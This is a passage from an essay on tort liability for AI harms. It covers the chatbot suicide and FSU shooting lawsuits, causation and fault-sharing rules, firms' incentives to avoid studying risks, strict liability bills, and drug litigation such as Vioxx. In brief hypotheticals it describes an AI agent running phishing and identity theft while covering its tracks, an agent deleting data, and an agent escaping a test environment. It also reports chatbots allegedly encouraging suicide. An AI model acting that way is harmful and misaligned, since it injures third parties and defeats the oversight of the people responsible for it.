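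OpenAI's remaining argument was that Adam had broken its rules. In its filing, the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as Lawler reports. The terms of use forbid teenagers to use the service without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to bypass its protections or use it for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). In product liability, misuse is usually a defence only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is some evidence that it did.

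The two sides also disagreed over the chat record. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December 17, the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. Both sides evidently thought the chats helped their case.

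Later plaintiffs have tried to avoid the argument about earlier risk. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old whose father sued in October 2026, was healthy and had no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, OpenAI has fewer other causes to point to. But the lack of a known cause is weaker evidence than the conversations, since suicides sometimes surprise everyone close to the person.

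### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, including Tiru Chabba. His widow, Vandana Joshi, is suing OpenAI for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and other torts, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). Her *Complaint* (2026) also names Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the attack, as a defendant.

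Part of the case is about the information ChatGPT gave Ikner. The suit alleges that he asked when the area near the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*, replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet". This is in effect a but-for argument that a gunman without ChatGPT would have looked up the same facts elsewhere. Reason adds that the questions did not obviously reveal murderous intent.

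The suit also claims that OpenAI should have noticed the danger and raised the alarm. According to CyberScoop, it alleges that ChatGPT could recall past conversations and that hundreds of chats, taken together, gave reason to think Ikner was planning something. Joshi says that OpenAI should have built in guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate, PBS reports. The fact that the information was publicly available does not rebut this claim, because a search engine that returned the same facts would not have held the same conversations.

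It is also hard to prove that an alarm would have prevented the attack. A reviewer would have had to take it seriously, the police would have had to respond in time, and their response would have had to stop the attack. With hypothetical chances of 70%, 60% and 60%, each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three happen is only about 25%. Joshi needs evidence about what the police would have done.

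OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument concerns foreseeability, which bears on both duty and proximate cause. It is the usual defence when a criminal's act comes between a defendant's carelessness and the victim's injury. Joshi has responded that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That response addresses a separate defence and would not prove causation even if the court agreed.

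### What courts have decided so far

The main rulings on chatbot deaths have dealt with whether and where the suits can go ahead. The surviving claims in *Garcia* included one for wrongful death, as Bloomberg Law reported, but the case settled before the plaintiff had to prove causation.

In another suit, the estate of a man named Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT led to a murder-suicide by convincing him that his mother was trying to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. The judge refused, but only because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, Courthouse News reported.

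In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve state suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Raine, and Tech Justice Law expects its October suits to join. Coordination could make general causation cheaper to prove, since the families can share experts on whether a chatbot can cause suicide or delusions. Each family will still need its own evidence of specific causation.

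### When nobody knows whose system did it

All these plaintiffs know which company to sue. The plaintiff in *Summers v. Tice* (1948) could not show which of two hunters had shot him in the eye. Both had fired carelessly in his direction, so each was 50% likely to have hit him, which is normally not enough to win. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. This rule works when every possible culprit was careless and is in court.

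*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved a much larger group. Around 200 companies had made DES, a drug that pregnant women took to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, the daughters could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The same court let them sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company that could not prove it hadn't made the pills had to pay in proportion to its market share, an approach called *market-share liability*.

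Dividing liability by market share makes sense when the products are identical, as the DES pills more or less were. If they differ, a safer company pays for some of its rivals' harms. Suppose two developers each have half the market and each cause 90 harms, so each pays for 90. If one cuts its harms to 10, the total falls to 100 and each pays for 50. The careful developer has prevented 80 harms but saves the cost of only 40.

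*Proportional liability* gives each claimant a share of her loss equal to the probability of causation. In the earlier example with a relative risk of 1.5, each of the 150 claimants would receive a third of her loss, so the developer would pay for the equivalent of the 50 harms it caused. At a relative risk of 2.5, it would pay 250 claimants 60% of their losses, equivalent to the 150 harms it caused. The developer could no longer avoid liability by staying below a threshold. Mixing heavy and light users would no longer help it either, because it would pay for 50 harms whether or not they were mixed. It would still gain by hiding cases. The main objection is that the rule is unfair to individuals, because people injured by the product get only a fraction of their loss while others receive money for harms it did not cause.

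*Loss of chance* is a related rule for cases in which the victim was already in danger. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis, so a strict but-for test would have defeated the claim, but the Washington court allowed it to proceed. On the simplest formula, damages for a $1 million loss would be $140,000, because the patient lost 14 percentage points of his chance of survival. American courts mostly confine the rule to medical malpractice. It would fit a mental health chatbot that failed to refer a suicidal patient to a doctor better than one that encouraged the suicide, because encouragement adds a new danger rather than taking away a chance of rescue.

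Some of these rules could be adapted to workflows that use several models. An accounting agent might use one model to read invoices and another to check payments. If the first misreads an invoice and the second misses the error, both are but-for causes and no special rule is necessary. Causation is harder to prove when the software routes each task to one of several models and doesn't record which one it used. *Summers* helps only if every supplier was careless. A court could divide the loss by each model's share of the traffic, but models' error rates differ much more than the risks of DES pills did. Holding the deployer responsible would often be simpler, since it chose the routing software and could have kept the record. Loss of chance might suit a checking model. If careless configuration cut its detection rate from 80% to 50%, the victim's chance of avoiding the loss fell by 30 percentage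 points.

Causation is harder to prove for altered open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, so there may be thousands of possible culprits, few of whom will ever be in court. Dividing liability by market share is also difficult, because the copies are no longer alike and free downloads don't translate into market shares. The victim may be able to identify only the original developer, which can argue that the alteration was an intervening act, or that the culprit would have used another open model if this one had not existed. Proportional liability could in principle handle the second argument if someone could estimate how much each release raised the rate of harm. That estimate would need incident data that identify the model, and victims often lack such data.

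### Dividing the fault

Once a court knows who contributed to a harm, it has to divide responsibility for the damages. Most American states reduce a victim's award by her own share of the fault, and many award nothing once that share reaches 50% or 51%. A few award nothing to a victim who was even slightly at fault. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, while *joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the whole award from any one defendant, which matters when another has no money.

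Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which replaced its earlier AI Act, divides fault between developers and deployers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it does so by relative fault in suits under the state's anti-discrimination law over consequential decisions that a covered system materially influenced. Each firm then has a reason to produce evidence against the other, which could make the harm more legible. However, firms can agree by contract beforehand who will bear such losses, and then neither gains much by exposing the other.

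Jurors usually divide the fault, and an AI system cannot be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would assign to it. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, and each judged two of four invented accidents: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They divided it again after learning that the AI system could not legally bear fault. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise the percentages.

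Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed it in 40% of responses about the leaked manuscript and 37% about the deleted data, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. In the first two, the deployer had contributed to the harm by design. Blame was only weakly correlated with how human-like participants considered AI systems, at 0.12 for perceived agency and 0.11 for perceived feeling.

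When participants could no longer assign a share to the AI system, they often gave that share to someone other than the deployer. Three participants began with the same split for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Their second answers differed a good deal. The last two columns apply those answers to a $100,000 loss under several liability.

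| Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer pays | Victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI system (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user. Treating all of these as misplaced blame assumes that the deployer should absorb the whole share. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, as in the second row, too much blame went to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 responses (27%). The lower figure seems safer. Even so, no comparison group answered twice without the change, so part of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas real jurors would hear evidence and argue with one another.

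The result still suggests that a firm could save money by presenting its AI system as an independent actor, even where the law rules out autonomy as a defence. A juror who sees the system that way may shift some of the blame to the user or the victim without noticing.

Telling participants about the money made little difference. Of 258 responses from participants who learned of a rule with a sharp cutoff, 10 crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the award, and gave the same reasons as before. Across all the rules, outcomes shifted by an estimated 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

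Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without many jurors inventing fault to reach the richer defendant. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products released after December 9, 2026, already allow joint and several liability. In the third row of the table, it would let the victim collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000 if the user had no money. It would not help in the 23 responses where the AI system's blame shifted only to the victim, because that shift reduces the award itself.

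## What the developer knew, and the incentive not to find out

Jurors can divide fault only among parties who were careless, and whether a developer was careless depends largely on what it knew, or should have known, about the risk. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a firm should take a precaution if it costs less than P × L, where P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the loss from that accident.

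Suppose a safeguard costs $5,000 and would prevent a $10 million accident. If the firm reasonably estimates the probability of the accident (P) at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss (P × L) is $1,000, and the firm can lawfully leave the safeguard out. If the firm then runs a test that raises its estimate to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10,000, and leaving the safeguard out becomes negligent, even though the actual danger hasn't changed.

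Knowledge also matters in claims for failure to warn, since a maker has to warn of risks it knows or should know about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, which meant they had to keep up with the science and test their products. Knowledge often matters even under strict product liability. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), the California Supreme Court let an asbestos maker raise the state-of-the-art defence, which is that nobody could have known of the danger when it sold the product.

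Punitive damages require a worse state of mind. In California, a plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must tie that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent, so the company lowers its exposure if bad test results never reach its executives. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), the evidence included Ford's own crash tests showing that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

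The law distinguishes several kinds of knowledge. Suppose a companion chatbot slowly makes some lonely users more isolated.

| Kind of knowledge | In the example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | An internal study finds the effect | Negligence, failure to warn and, if executives ignore the study, punitive damages |
| Constructive knowledge (what a reasonable firm would have known) | Complaints point to the effect, but nobody looks into them | Negligence and failure to warn |
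| Wilful blindness | A manager suspects the effect and cancels the study to avoid confirming it | Usually the same claims as actual knowledge |

Wilful blindness is hard to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. State courts can define the term differently in injury cases, but a plaintiff will generally need some evidence that the developer suspected a problem. If a manager rejected a study and wrote only that it was too expensive, there may be no such evidence. If nobody at the firm ever raised the possibility of harm, the firm is at worst negligent.

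### The argument that liability rewards ignorance

Critics think these rules discourage firms from investigating their own products, because tests create documents that prove what a firm knew, and that proof raises its liability.

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) is the best-known version of this argument. It concerns slow-acting harms, such as cancers that appear decades after exposure to a chemical. At the time, more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. Some of the missing knowledge was impractical to obtain. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. But much of the knowledge was missing only because nobody had paid for ordinary studies. Courts made plaintiffs bear the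 consequences of both kinds of missing knowledge.

In Wagner's account, causation matters at least as much as knowledge. A maker that does no research enjoys "immunity for ignorance", because victims need scientific evidence that the product can cause their kind of injury, and nobody but the maker is likely to produce that evidence. The US government had completed animal cancer studies on only 308 of the 594 substances that its agencies had nominated for them, and each study took six to eight years.

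A maker that does investigate faces what Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge", because its results may give plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. The state-of-the-art defence should protect careful testers, but they cannot rely on it. New Jersey's highest court allowed it in a drug case in 1984 and refused it in an asbestos case two years later. If a court decides that a testing programme fell slightly short, the maker loses the defence and plaintiffs can still use the results.

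Wagner proposed that courts presume causation when a maker had not done basic testing, and let the maker try to disprove it. Margaret Berger, in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), proposed dropping proof of general causation altogether. A company would be liable if it failed to develop and share important information about its product's risks, but not if it met this duty. The main objection to both proposals is that companies could have to pay for illnesses their products did not cause.

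Wagner returned to the problem in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), which proposes that firms should have to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. The proposal builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", in which a court orders the defendant to pay for research into its product's effects. The research would give later victims evidence too, but someone still has to bring the first case without it.

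### Does the argument hold?

Wagner's 80% figure is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. Safety studies cost money and regulators seldom demanded them, so chemical makers might have skipped them even if nobody could sue.

AI developers' tests clearly create documents, since the computers that run them store the results and engineers discuss them in writing. The claim that knowledge raises liability needs more qualification, because a firm can act on what it learns. A firm that buys the $5,000 safeguard after its test has met its duty. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also gives such fixes some protection, barring plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that a firm was careless. But federal courts have generally not extended that protection to the investigation that led to the fix.

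Ignorance can itself be a breach. *Borel* required makers to test, and a firm cannot excuse itself just by showing that its competitors test as little as it does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. Good testing can also help a defendant. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that makes rigorous pre-deployment testing one of the factors in deciding whether an AI model is defective.

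None of this helps much when causation is hard to prove. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chatbot causes a slow harm, which would cost its users $100 million. A $2 million study would reveal the harm, and a $5 million fix would then prevent $80 million of it. Without the study, victims can prove causation for 5% of the harm. With it, they can prove causation for 60% of the $20 million that remains. Under ordinary negligence, half of the claims that pass the causation test also succeed in proving carelessness. The developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, would be:

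| Rule | No study | Study and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Negligence, with full protection for a firm that studies and fixes the harm | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Negligence, with failure to study always a breach | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Strict liability | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Failure to study is a breach, and courts also presume causation | 20.0 | 4.2 |

The study would cut the total expected cost from $20 million to $7 million, yet the developer would skip it under every rule except the last. Even complete protection from lawsuits would not persuade it to run the study, because it expects so little liability if it stays ignorant. Under ordinary negligence, the study would pay for itself only if victims could already prove causation for more than 42% of the harm. The presumption works in this example, though the $20 million leaves out anything the developer would pay for illnesses that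 its chatbot did not cause.

Despite the liability risk, developers test because they need to know whether a new model works and because customers and regulators ask for results. They also publish findings that plaintiffs can use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was roughly 1.2 million of its 800 million or so weekly users. So liability does not stop the largest AI developers from testing altogether. It is more plausible that it steers them away from certain questions. OpenAI's estimate, for example, covers what people typed but not what happened to them afterwards.

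### Harms that are cheap not to study

Wagner confined the argument to latent harms, because people who suffer an immediate injury can usually prove its cause themselves. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, the company doesn't need the developer's research to know that the data is gone.

It is also hard for a developer to stay ignorant of failures that show up in a single answer. If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3/n would produce at least one failure about 95% of the time. The figure of three million animals comes from this rule. A developer can run three million simulated conversations far more easily than a laboratory can test three million mice. Outside researchers with access to the model can run many of the same tests, so the developer gains little by not running them. Simulated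 users may not behave like real ones, which leaves some failures for the public to find.

A person might gradually become dependent on a chatbot, withdraw from friends or lose a skill over a year or more, and any of these can happen for other reasons. Studying these effects takes a long time and requires usage data, most of which only the developer or deployer has. Data on exposure to chemicals was also lacking. In a National Research Council sample that Wagner cites, nobody could find the data needed to estimate human exposure for 36% of the substances.

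Some research on slow effects exists. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks in a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial cannot show that heavy use caused the loneliness, and four weeks is short for a harm that may take years. A longer study would cost more and give plaintiffs better evidence, so a firm will put it off if the ignorance argument is right.

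Wagner argued in the abstract of a 2004 article that when the stakes are high, firms invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. The Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public* reproduces the abstract.

### Putting lawyers in charge of the investigation

A firm that needs to know what went wrong can try to keep the answer out of court. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) studied how companies do this after hackers break into their systems. They interviewed more than 60 people who work on such incidents, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers.

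Lawyers often coordinate the whole response to a cyberattack, and Schwarcz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the belief that a lawyer's involvement can keep the findings confidential in a later lawsuit. To protect privilege, lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations for preventing the next attack. They also restricted who could see the findings, which could exclude the company's own security staff. The company therefore learned less from the investigation than it could have.

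The legal tests encourage companies to limit who sees an investigation's findings. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, several factors help separate legal advice from ordinary business, including whether outside lawyers hired and supervised the investigators, who paid the investigators, and whether they worked with anyone other than the lawyers. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over its investigators' report on a data breach at the bank. Capital One had hired the investigators under an existing contract, paid them at first from a business budget, and shared the report with about 50 employees. A company that reads the ruling will probably show its next report to fewer people.

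This is better evidence than Wagner had that liability changes how firms handle knowledge. However, interviews can show why people avoid written findings, but not how often they do or how many later attacks a fuller report would have prevented. The interviewees were not a random sample, and investigators may have resented the lawyers who restricted them. The study mostly covers the period after an incident, when a lawsuit is already likely. A firm that hides the results of an investigation at that stage might still test its products thoroughly before release.

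An AI developer whose agent has broken out of a test environment faces much the same choice as a hacked company, though it may have more reason to write things down, because its engineers need the details to correct the model. Schwarcz and colleagues favoured making an investigation's confidentiality independent of whether lawyers are involved, so that investigators could write useful reports without sending them through a law firm. Privilege over internal research has also become an issue in the social media litigation, where it concerns Meta's lawyers and researchers.

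### Strict liability as a cure

Under strict liability, proof of what a developer knew would matter much less. Shavell showed that strictly liable firms investigate whenever the knowledge is worth its cost, which suggests that strict liability would remove the incentive not to find out. Wagner objected that this result assumes victims can get evidence of causation from somewhere other than the firm.

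The table shows why this assumption matters. Moving from negligence to strict liability raises the expected cost of ignorance by $0.5 million, but it raises the cost of the study by $1.2 million. This is because the developer must now pay everyone whom the study helps to prove causation, so it has even more reason to avoid the study. If victims could prove causation for 90% of the harm with or without the study, studying and fixing the harm would instead save the developer $4.2 million under negligence and $11.4 million under strict liability. Strict liability therefore encourages research into harms that are already easy to trace, such as damage from an agent that leaves clear access records. For slow harms to users, it no longer penalizes the developer for knowing about a risk, but the developer still gains by hiding causation.

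The best case for strict liability rests mainly on the limits of negligence. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that courts define reasonable care narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all. A strictly liable company has to ask that second question itself, because it pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

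Weil also thinks liability suits a field where experts disagree so much about the risks. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous a system is, whereas a court can wait until someone is hurt. And bystanders need more protection than customers, who can at least switch to a competitor.

Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, applies this reasoning to a narrow set of cases. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it does so by sending phishing emails and stealing people's identities, covering its tracks so that a careful user would not notice. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified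 the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Some torts require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. The bill handles this with a rebuttable presumption: the court takes a point as proved unless the other side disproves it. If a jury would infer the intention from a human's behaviour, it would infer the same about the AI system. The victims would no longer have to prove what the developer knew. But they would still have to find out that an AI system was behind the emails and whose it was, which is hard when the agent has hidden the evidence.

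The Future of Life Institute's second model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms. Victims would have to show that a frontier model caused the harm, but they would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control.

### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan would rather improve negligence law than replace it, and he proposes a *malfunction doctrine* borrowed from product liability. A plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model behaved much as a human criminal would, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect. The phishing victims could use this rule too. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it took proper care, so it would have a reason to run good tests and keep the results.

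Negligence trials also reveal more than strict liability trials about how a developer makes decisions. Plaintiffs ask for test results and internal warnings because they have to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, some of that material would be irrelevant, and a judge could refuse to order its disclosure. Strict liability might make it easier for victims to win but leave the public knowing less about how to prevent the next accident.

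The usual economic objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system whose benefits exceed its harms should remain worth building. That is true if the developer can earn enough from those benefits. Suppose an open-weight model produces $100 million of value for its users and $10 million of harm. Society is better off with it, but a developer that gives it away earns nothing from it to pay the $10 million. Kahn warns that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' markets. One reason could be that a developer that has to pay for its customers' accidents would prefer to run the service itself.

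Other critics don't trust courts to govern AI. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, thinks that norms around AI are too unsettled for existing tort law, that judges lack the technical expertise, and that differing state rules would hurt small developers most. Weil replies that the basic elements of negligence hardly vary between states and that strict liability sets no compliance rules that could differ.

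Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed a compromise in which companies or a standards body would set best practices and a company that met them would get a safe harbour from liability, according to a passage a reader quotes on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball doesn't reject tort law entirely. He drafted a statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, to clarify and reinforce the common law while a three-year "learning period" holds off a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations.

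A safe harbour would give firms a strong reason to run the tests the standard lists, but little reason to look for harms it omits. Firms that help write the standard would also have some interest in leaving out slow harms.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

Several proposals in Congress would change what plaintiffs have to prove. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Mondaq, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). Senate negotiators were also seeking a duty of care in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty limited to foreseeable harm would keep the developer's knowledge central to the case. Rep. Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI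 liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act seems to depart further from negligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. When its sponsors released an outline on November 19, they emphasised safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, and the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs did not mention liability to third parties. As of December 4, the bill was still a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

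If "unintended" means that a developer pays even for actions it could not have foreseen, the clause is a form of strict liability and resembles the Rhode Island bill. Hashim and colleagues describe no defence for careful developers and no change to the rules on proving causation. The clause would help a supplier whose server an escaped agent wipes, but probably not a user whom a companion chatbot has slowly isolated, because a user is not normally a third party.

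## Drug litigation: what it exposed and what it hid

AI lawsuits are too recent to show whether liability mostly prevents harm or mostly hides it, but Americans have sued drug makers for decades. *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (Kesselheim and Avorn, 2007) reviewed litigation over eight drugs with serious side effects and found that, in every case, lawsuits brought out safety data that clinical trials and routine regulation had not.

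One of the eight was cerivastatin (Baycol), a cholesterol drug that Bayer withdrew after doctors linked it to 31 deaths. Court documents showed that by 1999 Bayer had received reports suggesting the drug carried ten times the risk of severe muscle breakdown seen with similar drugs, and that it had not processed all of those reports. A company official wrote that Bayer would have to hand over bad news if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for it, "but if we don't have it, we can't give it to them".

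Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that were already famous for litigation, so their review cannot show how often lawsuits turn up anything useful. They also give the counterexample of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that was probably safe. Its maker stopped selling it after suits with poor scientific support blamed it for birth defects.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. In a trial called VIGOR, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious injuries to the stomach and gut, but more of its users had heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it. The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Their published article left out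 three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and according to Kesselheim and Avorn, only a subpoena five years later brought the missing data to light.

Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx in September 2004 because of another of its trials, APPROVe, which compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 people with a history of colon polyps. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. The main evidence of general causation therefore came from a trial, and plaintiffs did not need discovery to get it.

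A relative risk of 1.92 gives a probability of causation of 0.92/1.92, or 48%. A court that insisted on a doubled risk would reject every claim that relied on APPROVe alone, even though Vioxx had apparently caused nearly half of the injuries. The trial was also far too small to distinguish 48% from 51%. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 1.19 to 3.11, which corresponds to a probability of causation between 16% and 68%.

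Texas requires evidence that a drug doubled the risk of harm. In *Merck v. Garza* (2011), its Supreme Court overturned a verdict for the family of a man who had died of a heart attack after taking 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day for less than a month. The court required at least two studies showing a statistically significant doubling of the risk in people like him. The VIGOR trial had found that the risk more than doubled, but its patients took 50 milligrams a day, and for much longer.

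Most claimants never faced this test. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest. Claimants qualified by documenting a heart attack or stroke, at least 30 pills and recent use, and did not have to prove specific causation. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate that Vioxx may have caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, a third or more of them fatal. At the upper figure, the settlement comes to about $40,000 per event, which is very little for a death or a disabling stroke.

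What the lawsuits added was evidence about Merck's own knowledge. Richard Kronmal, a biostatistician, saw internal documents while working for a plaintiff's lawyer. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, compared them with what Merck had told the FDA and published in journals. The documents concerned two trials, numbered 091 and 078, in which about 2,150 older people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems took Vioxx or a placebo. Merck counted the deaths in two ways within a few months (each cell gives Vioxx first, then placebo):

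| Count | Trial 091 | Trial 078 | Both trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 and 3 | 21 and 9 | 34 and 12 |
| Report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 and 8 | 15 and 9 | 29 and 17 |

The internal analysis followed the *intention-to-treat* principle, which keeps all patients in the group they started in, even if they stop taking the drug. It found that patients on Vioxx had about three times the risk of death of those on placebo (hazard ratio 2.99, 95% CI 1.55 to 5.77). For trial 078, the report to the FDA apparently left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. That method misses a patient who falls ill from the drug, stops taking it and dies a month later. For trial 091, the report included deaths in the three months after the trial ended, which added five deaths to the placebo group and one to the Vioxx group.

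The choice of method could have mattered in court. If both figures are treated as relative risks, the internal figure gives a probability of causation of 67%, and the FDA figure, about 1.7, gives 42%. Neither figure would apply easily to a younger arthritis patient, but a firm can evidently move a result across the threshold by choosing how to count.

The FDA noticed the excess deaths anyway, and in December 2001 it asked whether the trial's safety board and ethics committees knew about them. Merck replied that there was no safety board, that it had not told the ethics committees, and that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Trial 078 continued for about two more years, during which 20 more people died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. The FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003, and the journal articles that followed described Vioxx as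 "generally well tolerated".

Merck called the criticism "false, misleading" or lacking context and said that it had provided complete mortality data, according to American Medical News (2008). That doesn't explain why the FDA had to wait two years for an analysis that Merck already had. But the case shows how important it is for a regulator to have its own copy of the data, since the FDA had raised the alarm long before Kronmal saw any documents.

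Litigation also changed who reported injuries. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking* shows that after the VIGOR results appeared, doctors sent the FDA about as many reports of Vioxx side effects as before, while lawyers sent substantially more. This put more injuries on record, but reports from lawyers looking for clients are a poor guide to how common an injury is.

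### From Paxil to Avandia

The clearest example of litigation exposing a risk is a lawsuit over one drug that eventually brought a risk of another to light. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over its antidepressant Paxil. He alleged that GSK had withheld results indicating that Paxil worked no better than a placebo in children and teenagers, and in some cases was more likely to cause suicidal thoughts. According to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*, the suit cited a 1998 memo about managing the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact".

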